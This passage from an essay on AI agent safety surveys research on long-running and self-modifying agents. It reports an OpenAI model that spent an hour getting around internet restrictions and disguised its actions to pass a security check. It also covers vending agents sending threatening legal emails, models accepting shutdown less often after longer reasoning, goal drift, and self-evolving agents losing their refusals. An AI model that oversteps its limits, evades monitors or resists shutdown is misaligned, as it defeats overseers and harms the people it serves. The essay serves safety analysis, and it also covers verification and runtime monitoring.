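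*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes two further findings that don't fit a constant hazard. Coding agents that are about to fail show measurable signs of strain, and failures cluster at a particular stage of a run. Both findings suggest that something changes during the run, but they concern task failures, and an agent can fail a task without doing anything unsafe.

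### Agents that drift from their goals

An agent can also work competently towards the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available share served one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. They scored drift from 0, meaning the agent followed its instructions as well as it did without any pressure, to 1, the maximum.

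In one experiment, the agents received simulated news reports and emails promoting the opposite goal for 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year. When the goal was stated simply, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if their task was to make profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was to cut emissions. A more forceful instruction removed most of the drift away from the assigned goal.

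Run length had a clearer effect in another experiment, where the agents had to pursue profits temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the temporary phase, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares, although under the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

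Arike and colleagues then tested why a long first phase caused drift. When they replaced this phase with one meaningless message of the same length, the agents usually drifted much less. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern of their earlier replies, and the distance from the original instruction mattered less. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

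Newer models did better in *Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026). The team tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with an explicit instruction and 30 steps of pressure. Apart from minor fluctuations, all scored zero for goal drift except GPT-4o mini, which the team had included for comparison.

The team then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and gave its log to a newer model to continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had scored zero for drift on their own, continued the drift they inherited. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. Real agents may inherit similar logs, since *History Anchors* (2026) points out that an agent's record may include actions by a faulty planner, a less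 safe model or an attacker.

The handover experiment is good evidence that late behaviour can depend on the contents of the log. It also suggests that the owner can test for this kind of failure without waiting, by giving her agent a long log full of small mistakes and seeing what it does next. But she would need realistic logs, and an agent may react differently to its own mistakes than to another model's.

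Shortening the log has risks too. *The Horizon Gap* describes a study in which an agent's goal shifted because its earlier text was replaced by summaries, which can drop material without anyone noticing. Another paper, *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), reports that agents follow prohibitions less reliably in long contexts but keep following instructions to do something. If that is generally true, an agent may exceed a spending limit that exists only as a sentence in its instructions, while a limit in the payment code would still apply because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

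### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents over much longer runs in a simulated vending-machine business built by the company Andon Labs. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order products by email, stock the machine and set prices. A run could last 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. The agent could read only the latest 30,000 tokens at a time, so it had to keep notes of anything older.

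Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that went badly wrong.

These runs often went wrong in the same way. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. It could have waited a few hours. In its shortest run, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, declared it closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of not delivering and eventually demanded $30,926.50 with one second's notice. These emails were simulated, but similar ones from a real firm could do harm.

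Two of the explanations fit different parts of these failures. Any delivery could lead to the first mistake, so a longer run gave more chances for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, while in other runs it sold goods for months. After the mistake, the agent kept reading its own complaints and rarely recovered, which looks more like gradual change.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because their memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day on which memory was full and the average day on which sales stopped was only 0.167. This is weak evidence, because with nine models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up. In a separate test of GPT-4o mini, agents that could read more of their history did worse.

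These were early 2025 models, and the benchmark has since changed. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* also notes that a final result reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. A year-end balance can't show whether an agent became more likely to fail as the year went on, so testers who want to know this need to record when each run first went wrong.

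### Does longer reasoning make a model less safe?

A model can also produce a long run of text before it acts. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning leads to worse answers. One task was to count two objects in a question that also contained irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned for longer. When the question contained five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest.

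They also asked models multiple-choice questions related to safety, including whether they would accept being turned off. The results differed by model:

| | Answers that accepted being turned off, with less reasoning | With more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71–72% | 71–72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |

Longer reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4's answers less safe and o3's slightly safer. On most of the other safety questions, the length of reasoning made little consistent difference. Claude's longer answers also often included doubts about whether its preference for staying on was real. A model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what it would do if someone tried to turn it off, but the experiment shows that a test with short reasoning can give a different result from one with long reasoning.

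Some of the same researchers later asked whether models that reason for longer make consistent mistakes or erratic ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that makes the same mistake every time, such as always paying the same fraudster, scores 0, while one that makes a different mistake each time scores close to 1.

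In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. This may be partly because models spend longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but still had higher error-incoherence.

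These results count somewhat against hidden triggers as an explanation for ordinary errors. If every run reached the same trigger, they would all fail the same way, and the error would be mostly bias. But a trigger could depend on something that varies between runs, and a trigger that first occurs after millions of steps would not affect a test this short.

When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, most models became more accurate and their errors became slightly less incoherent, though Claude Sonnet 4's errors did not. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced the variance, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as payments that have left the firm's account.

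### What OpenAI saw in a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, it did things that OpenAI's earlier evaluations hadn't caught, and the company suspended access to it.

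In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. The model instead followed conflicting instructions from a public project, spent an hour finding a way around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, and published the results. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same restrictions. In another case, the model tried to see other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing to get past the check.

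These were real unsafe acts, and a short test could have missed them. But the model was persistent from the beginning, rather than starting out safe and becoming unsafe after an hour. The extra time gave it more chances to find a weakness. A tester who stopped it after ten minutes might have seen no breach, but could have noticed that it was still trying to get past the restrictions.

OpenAI also reports that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After the company trained a model to remember them better, that model stayed aligned for longer. This is the best evidence from a developer that some late failures come from gradual change. But the report gives no failure rates for different run lengths, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better memory.

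OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole runs and restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted acts, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In the several weeks after restoring access, it saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the length of runs in real use.

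### How short are the tests?

Safety evaluations are often much shorter than that:

| | Longest run | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 10 turns | Unsafe acts under pressure from an automated attacker |
| Menon and colleagues | 52 steps, the first 42 by a weaker model | Goal drift |
| Arike and colleagues | 74 steps, over 100,000 tokens | Goal drift |
| Backlund and Petersson | 2,000 messages, about 25 million tokens | Business results and breakdowns |
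| OpenAI | Possibly days or weeks | Unwanted acts in internal use |

METR's time horizons can't be added to this table directly, because they measure human working time and an agent may finish the same work much faster. But Arike and colleagues noted in 2025 that agents were already writing millions of tokens to complete tasks that take an expert an hour, though the runs in their own study were much shorter. Agents can now do some tasks that take a person 16 hours.

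*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated safety evaluation, shows that short tests can miss unsafe behaviour. It normally gives an attacker four turns to lead an agent into such behaviour. When its developers allowed up to ten turns in the same 180 scenarios, the unsafe rate in a category called "Long-Horizon Instability" rose from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent.

The extra turns gave the attacker more opportunities, which alone could explain the whole increase, so it doesn't mean that agents became more vulnerable in the later turns. If the chance of failure were the same in every turn, a rate of 62.9 per cent after four turns would imply about 92 per cent after ten. The measured rate was lower, perhaps because some conversations ended early or some scenarios were harder to exploit.

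A similar caution applies to *SafetyDrift* (2026), which reports that all the agents in its experiments eventually violated a safety rule if nobody supervised them. It models each run as a chain of states that reflect what data the agent has seen, which tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. In such a model, an agent that always has some chance of reaching a violation will eventually reach one with probability 1, however small the chance. "Eventually" could therefore mean after ten steps or ten million. The more useful finding is that some types of task have a point of no return, after which a violation becomes very hard to avoid. This means the risk can depend on what an agent has already done, not just on how long it has been running.

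None of these results shows the delay that Turing's theorem allows, in which a system is safe until a long computation reaches a particular result. Instead, the vending agents misread deliveries, the investment agents copied earlier behaviour, and OpenAI's model kept looking for weaknesses. But even the vending runs, at 25 million tokens, were far too short to catch an agent that stayed safe until Pólya's pattern failed.

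One experiment does show that a language model can wait for a trigger it has been given. Arike and colleagues told their agents to change goals when the fund reached a certain size, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did so after more than 90,000 tokens. The trigger was harmless, and changing goals was the correct response. The same ability would let a model follow a harmful instruction of this form. But the researchers supplied the one tested here, and none of the failures in the other experiments suggests that a model had acquired such an instruction in ordinary training.

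## What changes when the system keeps adding to or rewriting itself?

A check at integration covers only the program that exists on that day. If the firm's agent later writes itself a new tool, adds to its notes or retrains its scheduling routine, the firm is running a different program, and the old result may no longer hold. The changed program can be unsafe even when every part the agent adds is safe by itself.

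### Two safe parts that overspend together

Suppose that in January the agent adopts a drafting tool, which reads invoices and writes payment orders to a file called *orders*. The owner reviews the file on Fridays, deletes any orders she doesn't want paid, and pays the rest. The tool has no connection to the bank, so an engineer can easily prove that it never sends a payment. In March the agent adopts a sending tool, which passes every order in the file to the bank and then empties the file. The engineer proves that this tool never makes up an order. If only the owner writes to the file, the sending tool pays exactly what she wants paid.

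When both tools run, the drafting tool writes an order for $12,000 and the sending tool pays it on Tuesday. Neither tool has changed since the engineer checked it, and her proofs are both still correct. But the first proof guaranteed the money's safety only if nothing else acted on the file, and the second only if nobody but the owner wrote to it.

Checking each new part against every existing one can miss dangers that need three or more parts. Suppose one tool writes drafts, another copies drafts into orders, and a third sends the orders. Any two of them are harmless without the third, but together they can turn a draft into a sent order. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs to check but more than a million combinations.

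The standard remedy, assume-guarantee reasoning, dates from the early 1980s. For each part, the engineer writes down what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. She proves each guarantee separately, then checks that every assumption follows from what the other parts guarantee. For the two tools, she might write:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | The recorded total equals the money sent so far | Each order it writes fits within what is left of the $10,000 |
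| Sending tool | Each order in the file fits within what is left | It sends each order once and adds it to the recorded total before the next order is written |

Each tool relies on the other, which looks circular. The circle does no harm if each guarantee depends only on what the other tool did at earlier steps. Let $D_n$ mean that the drafting tool has kept its guarantee up to step $n$, and $S_n$ the same for the sending tool. If both hold at the start, the engineer needs to prove

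$$D_n \wedge S_n \Rightarrow D_{n+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_n \wedge S_n \Rightarrow S_{n+1}.$$

The first uses only the drafting tool's code, and the second uses only the sending tool's. Together they form an invariant, so both guarantees always hold. This works for safety properties but not for liveness properties. If each tool is guaranteed only to act after the other has acted, both guarantees can hold while no bill ever gets paid.

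The method requires a complete list of what each part depends on. Suppose the agent adds a backup tool that restores last week's files after a crash. The backup tool doesn't handle payments, but if it restores an old copy of *orders*, the sending tool will pay last week's bills again. Every part that can write to *orders* therefore needs a guarantee about what it writes.

A better design needs fewer assumptions. If the sending tool itself checks each order against the remaining budget, the proof that spending stays within the limit doesn't depend on who writes to the file. It assumes only that nothing else can alter the tool's code or running total, or reach the bank another way. The agent can then add any number of drafting tools without a new proof about the limit. But if the agent can rewrite any part of itself, it can rewrite the sending tool too.

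### Code learned from inputs that nobody has seen

Remmelt Ellen, who credits Forrest Landry with the technical reasoning, argues that nobody can keep a general, self-maintaining learning system safe in the long run. Like Landry, he holds that control requires modelling a system and predicting its effects, but he emphasises that such a system learns by turning patterns from the outside world into new code. Its future code therefore depends on inputs nobody has yet, so nobody can simulate that code beforehand. The system can't either, since the purpose of learning is to take in patterns it did not already have.

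A commenter on Ellen's essay objected that this makes control difficult but not logically impossible. The commenter argued that whether an intelligent system can manage its own future changes depends on the system and its world, and that it is easy to describe simple worlds where it succeeds. The commenter added that engineers can install many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen replied that redundancy works for things like aircraft software, where conditions are stable enough to know what needs protecting, but that a system that keeps reconfiguring itself outgrows its original safeguards. He also thought that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

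Another commenter expected a capable, well-intentioned AI system could make sure its successors shared its intentions, so people wouldn't need to stay in control. Ellen asked for the reasoning, which was fair because the commenter mainly argued that humans would do the job worse.

Ellen is right that nobody can predict next year's code, but some guarantees don't require a prediction. The proof about the payment code covers every possible order, including orders from routines the agent hasn't learned yet. His argument therefore applies to guarantees that depend on what the learned code does, such as "never pay a fraudster", and to safeguards that the learned code can change. It is also stronger against his actual target, a system's total effect on its environment, because nobody knows how to write a check for that.

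Ellen quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2006 statement of what an impossibility proof would have to show. It could show that an AI system cannot copy or modify itself with a decision system that is knowably stable and has "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". Or it could show that nobody can reliably tie the system's decisions to the consequences its programmers intended as its picture of the world changes. Ellen's essay gives no such proof, because she leaves out formal reasoning for brevity.

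### How small risks add up

Yudkowsky's phrase "cumulative failure probability" refers to the risk over all changes together. Suppose the $i$-th change makes the agent unsafe with probability $p_i$, whatever happened at earlier changes. The chance that $N$ changes are all clean is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i).$$

If each change has a 0.001 chance of making a safe agent unsafe, about 37 per cent of agents would still be safe after 1,000 changes, and that share would keep falling towards zero. If the first change has a 0.001 chance and each later chance is half the one before, the chances add up to at most 0.002, so more than 99.8 per cent of agents would stay safe however many changes they went through.

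In general, as long as no single change is certain to fail, the chance of never failing stays above zero exactly when the sum of all the $p_i$ is finite. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, makes a finite sum one of two conditions for safe self-improvement. But a sum can be finite and still too large, or infinite and harmless in practice:

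| Chance of failure at the $n$-th change | First 1,000 all clean | First million all clean | Endlessly many all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| $0.001/n$ | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.001, then half as much each time | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the middle row the sum is infinite, so failure is eventually certain, but the chance of having had no failure stays above one half for more than $10^{300}$ changes. The owner should care about the total risk over the changes her agent will actually make.

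She should also ask whether each change carries a separate risk. Suppose every change must pass the same proof checker, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the checker has a flaw that would let an unsafe change through. All the changes then depend on one uncertain fact, so the chance that they are all safe is at least 99.9 per cent, even for a billion changes. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) makes this argument for proofs. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, and if those are true, using them again adds no significant new risk. If each change does carry a separate risk, keeping the total below 1 per cent over a billion changes requires a risk of less than one in 100 billion per change. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming this by testing would take about 300 billion tests without a failure for every change.

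A critic in the discussion of that work pointed out that statistics can also link failures. Suppose engineers can define a danger score that is never negative, reaches 1 before anything unsafe happens, and on average does not rise from one change to the next. If it starts at 0.001, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.001, however many changes follow. The score may jump from 0.001 to 1, provided the chance of this is no more than 1 in 1,000 and the score otherwise falls to 0. Yudkowsky replied that he would accept such a bound from any source, but doubted that its assumptions would be true. The difficulty for the owner would be finding such a score and showing that it doesn't rise on average.

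### A theorem about the next change

A June 2026 preprint claims to prove that no procedure can certify that a self-modifying AGI will stay safe. It appeared without peer review, and one of its main conclusions does not follow from its theorem.

The preprint models self-modification as a procedure $\Phi$ that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of the next version. From a first version $x_0$ we get $x_1=\Phi(x_0)$, $x_2=\Phi(x_1)$ and so on. Now take a property $P$ of the function that a program computes, such as "gives an answer for every input". The theorem makes three assumptions:

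- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- A program that never answers anything lacks $P$, and its next version lacks $P$ too.
- At least one program that has $P$ loses it at the next change.

Then no procedure can decide, for every program $x$, whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ either both have $P$ or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next change preserves whether this program has $P$".

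The preprint concludes from this that even if we know the current version has $P$, no procedure can tell us whether the next one will. Its own example refutes this. There, $P$ is "gives an answer for every input", and $\Phi$ turns every program into one that gives no answer except possibly on input 0. The next version therefore never has $P$, so if we know that the current version has it, we also know that the change will destroy it. The theorem's question is undecidable in this example only because no procedure can always tell whether the current version has $P$.

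For some ways of changing, knowing that a system is safe now does not always settle whether it will be safe after its next change. Suppose an agent currently pays nobody, and its notes contain some program $M$. Its next change will turn it into an agent that simulates $M$ and sends $12,000 to a stranger if $M$ halts. The current version is safe whatever $M$ is, but the next version is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever. A procedure that could always tell from the current version whether the next would be safe would therefore decide the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

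But the agent could instead spend up to a day on each new version it proposes, looking for a proof that the version never exceeds the spending limit. It switches if a sound checker accepts a proof, and otherwise keeps the version it has. If the first version is safe, every later one is too, by the same two-part argument that showed that *spent* never exceeds the limit.

The theorem does not cover this agent. No safe version ever becomes unsafe, which breaks the third assumption. The second assumption doesn't fit the spending limit either, since a program that never answers never overspends. The reduction by Melo and colleagues had the same problem, because it counted silent models as not aligned.

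The preprint accepts that its theorem may not apply if only a small, fixed set of changes is allowed, but says that this restriction reduces the system's capacity to improve itself. It also claims that lasting certification is possible only once a system has stopped changing what it computes. That second claim is wrong for the agent that changes itself only after proving the change safe. This agent could keep adopting better schedulers indefinitely, with each one sending its orders through the same payment check. It would give up only the versions whose safety it cannot prove in time.

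The preprint also warns that a system that doesn't wait for the result of a check will act for a while as an unchecked version. The agent can avoid this by having its old version keep paying the bills until the check is finished.

### Supervisors and limited checks

The preprint argues that an AI supervisor able to judge an AGI must be an AGI itself, so it may also change and needs a supervisor of its own. Adding more levels of supervision doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor at the top is still uncertified.

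This argument assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but a proof checker doesn't have to. Checking a proof takes very little ability, even when finding it takes a great deal, as in proof-carrying code. The levels of supervision can therefore end with a short, fixed program that people have examined line by line. This program will reject many safe versions of the system, but it doesn't need to work out everything the system might do.

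The preprint also proves that for any check that looks at a program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, one can construct a series of versions that all pass and are all unsafe. For instance, the versions could handle every test invoice correctly and pay double on all others. Constructing them requires knowing the tests in advance, and the preprint acknowledges that such a series is unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem is a good reason to hide the tests from a self-modifying system, although hidden tests may also miss a fault.

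The preprint then wrongly extends this limit to every verifier that finishes, on the grounds that no procedure can examine infinitely many inputs one by one. This mistake is similar to Agarwal's. A verifier can read the program as well as run it, so it doesn't have to examine each input separately.

### Changing only after a proof

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-rewriting machine that he called a Gödel machine. It runs an ordinary program alongside a search through proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its surroundings and its goal, which is to maximise some measure of utility. The machine carries out a rewrite only when the search finds a proof that the rewrite would lead to more expected utility than continuing to search. It may change any part of itself, including the proof search.

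Proving that a rewrite would increase the agent's utility does not prove that the rewrite is safe. If the agent's utility is the number of invoices it pays on time, it may be able to prove that deleting its spending check would increase that number. To prevent this, the owner would have to build the spending limit into the utility measure or require a second proof that the new version respects the limit.

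Another difficulty arises when the next version will base its own decisions on proofs. Suppose the agent and its proposed successor both reason with the same set of axioms $T$, and the successor will send a payment only after proving in $T$ that the payment is safe. To approve the successor for this reason, the agent needs to prove that everything the successor proves is true.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, stands in the way. Write $\Box S$ for "$S$ has a proof in $T$". For any axioms $T$ strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, the theorem states that

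$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box S \rightarrow S),\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } S.$$

Let $S$ be "sending payment 4,017 is safe". The agent can prove "if my successor proves that payment 4,017 is safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove that the payment is safe. It would therefore have to work out all its successor's decisions in advance, which would leave little point in having a more capable successor. $T$ also can't simply include a general statement that its own proofs are trustworthy, because that statement would cover the case where $S$ is $0=1$, and by Löb's theorem $T$ would then prove $0=1$.

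The agent can still trust a successor that reasons with weaker axioms. For example, $T_2$ might consist of $T_1$ plus the statement that whatever $T_1$ proves is true, $T_3$ might add the same statement about $T_2$, and so on. An agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. But each change moves one step down this sequence, so after 99 changes the agent has reached $T_1$ and can't approve another successor this way.

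Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the obstacle but describe the underlying puzzle as only partially solved. They also extended their method to environments the agent only partly knows and, very crudely, to probabilities.

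Probabilities are harder to work with than proofs, because new evidence can make a probable statement improbable but can't invalidate a correct proof. An agent that approves a successor as probably safe may therefore have to withdraw its approval later. Another open problem is how an agent with limited computing power should choose a successor. It can't find the best possible one, but accepting any successor that is good enough is too weak a rule.

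The logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues later gave a partial answer for probabilities. It tends to bring its current probabilities into line with information about its future ones. For example, given the information that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it assigns roughly that much now. Like its other guarantees, this one holds only in the long run.

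The owner can largely avoid the Löbian obstacle by not letting the agent replace its proof checker. Each new version then comes with its own proof about payments, which the same checker examines, so the agent never has to prove in advance that later versions' proofs will be sound. A critic of the 2013 work similarly proposed requiring a safety proof with every change and accepting the loss of changes that are safe but unprovable. The disadvantage is that the agent can never improve the checker on its own, and people have to approve any new checker on other grounds.

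### Changing after tests

Because proofs about learned programs are hard to obtain, developers have mostly built self-modifying systems that rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is named after Schmidhuber's proposal but does not require proofs. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to develop further. A good score on these tasks suggests that the agent will program well, but it is little evidence about whether the agent will commit forbidden acts that the tasks give it no chance to commit.

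*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) adds a limit on cumulative error. The user chooses the greatest acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement, say 5 per cent. The system divides this among all future changes, for instance 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on. It adopts a change only if the test results are strong enough to keep the risk of error within that change's share. The evidence so far comes from numerical and synthetic experiments and a short demonstration, which did not test whether the error limit holds over a long series of changes.

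This arrangement works much better for testing ordinary improvements than for limiting the risk of rare disasters. In a typical test of average performance, halving the permitted chance of a wrong verdict adds a fixed number of trials, so the thirtieth change needs only six or seven times as many as the first. But suppose the owner wants to show that the agent's chance of overspending is below 0.001 after the first change, with that limit halving at each later change. By the $3/n$ rule, the first change needs 3,000 clean tests and the thirtieth about 1.6 trillion. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* also considers statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as those that affect how a system interprets its goals.

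Scrivens reaches a similar conclusion about a gate that scores every proposed change and accepts those above a threshold. In one example, the scores of safe and unsafe changes each follow a bell curve, and the safe average is one standard deviation higher. The gate has to judge a million changes and may accept no more than one unsafe change in a million. The threshold therefore has to be about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. Even if all million changes were safe, the gate would accept only about 87 of them.

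Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, which means it can prove half of the safe changes. The result depends heavily on how well the scores separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If the two groups' average scores were six standard deviations apart, the first gate would accept about 89 per cent of safe changes at the same threshold. But in three systems that Scrivens tested for the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the averages were less than 0.1 standard deviations apart. At that separation, the gate would accept one or two safe changes in a million.

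The proving gate is quite simple. Suppose a network is a distance $m$ away from doing anything forbidden, and that changing its stored numbers by a distance $d$ can bring it closer by at most $Ld$. Any change smaller than

$$r=\frac{m}{L}$$

is then certain to be safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable numbers, and the gate accepted 35.2 per cent of safe changes. It accepted no unsafe ones as long as $L$ was right, but at this size $L$ was an estimate. Scrivens could prove a value only for up to 17,408 numbers.

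The radius $r$ limits the total distance from the version whose margin was measured. A thousand small steps in one direction can lead out of the safe region even if each is far shorter than $r$, so the gate has to add them up or measure a new margin. The method also requires a numerical measure of how close the system is to the forbidden act. Distance works for hitting an obstacle, but it is hard to define a measure of how close a routine is to paying a fraudster.

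### Agents that became less safe as they learned

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to safety when agents change their own model, memory, tools or workflow without any such gate.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of programming tasks for three rounds and saved a summary of the strategies that had worked. Nobody retrained the model. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the saved strategies in its context:

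| | Before | With the saved strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with the strategies neither refused nor succeeded. A safety check on the model alone would have missed the whole effect, because the model was the same in both tests.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory. Shao and colleagues tested seven models that were leading at the time, giving them records of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and the feedback on each. A customer-service agent that had learned to associate refunds with good feedback began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models chose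 such actions in more than 60 per cent of the 40 test cases, though GPT-5 did so least often. Shao and colleagues wrote those cases by hand, so this figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

Safety declined gradually when models trained themselves. Shao and colleagues let two versions of Qwen2.5-7B invent coding problems and learn from solving them for 200 steps. In tests every ten steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests showed a clear downward trend. An agent trained to use a computer originally refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but did neither after training itself on tasks it had failed.

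These results don't fit the assumption that each change carries a small, independent chance of disaster. The damage built up from one change to the next, without anyone attacking the agents. A gradual decline is easier to deal with than a late trigger, because repeating the same safety test every ten steps would reveal it and the owner could then go back to an earlier version. Shao and colleagues used models from 2025, so newer ones may decline less.

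Their experiments with tools most closely resemble the case of the two payment tools. Agents built on leading models wrote tools for one task and reused them in others, and in over 76 per cent of cases they created and reused tools with possible security weaknesses. When the agents looked for tools on the internet, they failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time. Reuse itself caused some of the harm, as when an agent exposed private data by taking a tool from one kind of work to another.

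## Can an unsafe act be stopped during the run if it could not be predicted?

A monitor can stop an unsafe act that nobody predicted if it can detect the act before it takes effect and block it without causing other harm. The payment code that compares each order with *spent* is such a monitor. Security researchers have worked out which rules monitors can enforce, and control engineers use monitors to safely run software that is too complex to verify.

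### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and end the run if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system file-access controls work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do later or would have done with different input. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

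Let $T(\sigma)$ mean that a run $\sigma$ passes the monitor's test, and let $\sigma_i$ be its first $i$ steps. The test has to meet two conditions, where $\tau$ is any finite stretch of a run:

$$\neg T(\tau)\Rightarrow \forall\sigma:\neg T(\tau\sigma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg T(\sigma)\Rightarrow \exists i:\neg T(\sigma_i).$$

The left-hand condition requires that if a stretch fails the test, every continuation of it fails too. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable stretch pass on the chance that later steps will correct it. The right-hand condition requires every failing run to fail by some definite step, because the monitor has to intervene at a definite time. A rule that meets both conditions for every run is a safety property.

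A monitor therefore can't enforce "every valid invoice eventually gets paid", because no finite log violates it. It also has trouble enforcing confidentiality. Suppose the scheduling routine must not reveal staff salaries through the amounts it pays. A payment of $1,412 is a leak if its last three digits depend on somebody's salary, but not if the routine would have paid the same amount anyway. To distinguish these cases, the monitor would need the amount the routine would have paid if the salary had been different, which the log doesn't contain.

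There are also some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The same is true of the firm's rule that every invoice must be paid within thirty days. If an invoice is still unpaid on day 29, a monitor can end the routine, but the deadline will still pass. If the rule counted the routine's own steps instead of days, ending the run would stop the count and prevent the violation.

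### Undecidable beforehand, enforceable during the run

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, examined the further condition that some procedure can apply the test to any finite stretch of a run and always finish. They proved that the rules meeting all these conditions are exactly those for which a procedure can list every program that breaks them. The spending limit is one of these rules, because running all programs for more and more steps eventually reveals each one that overspends.

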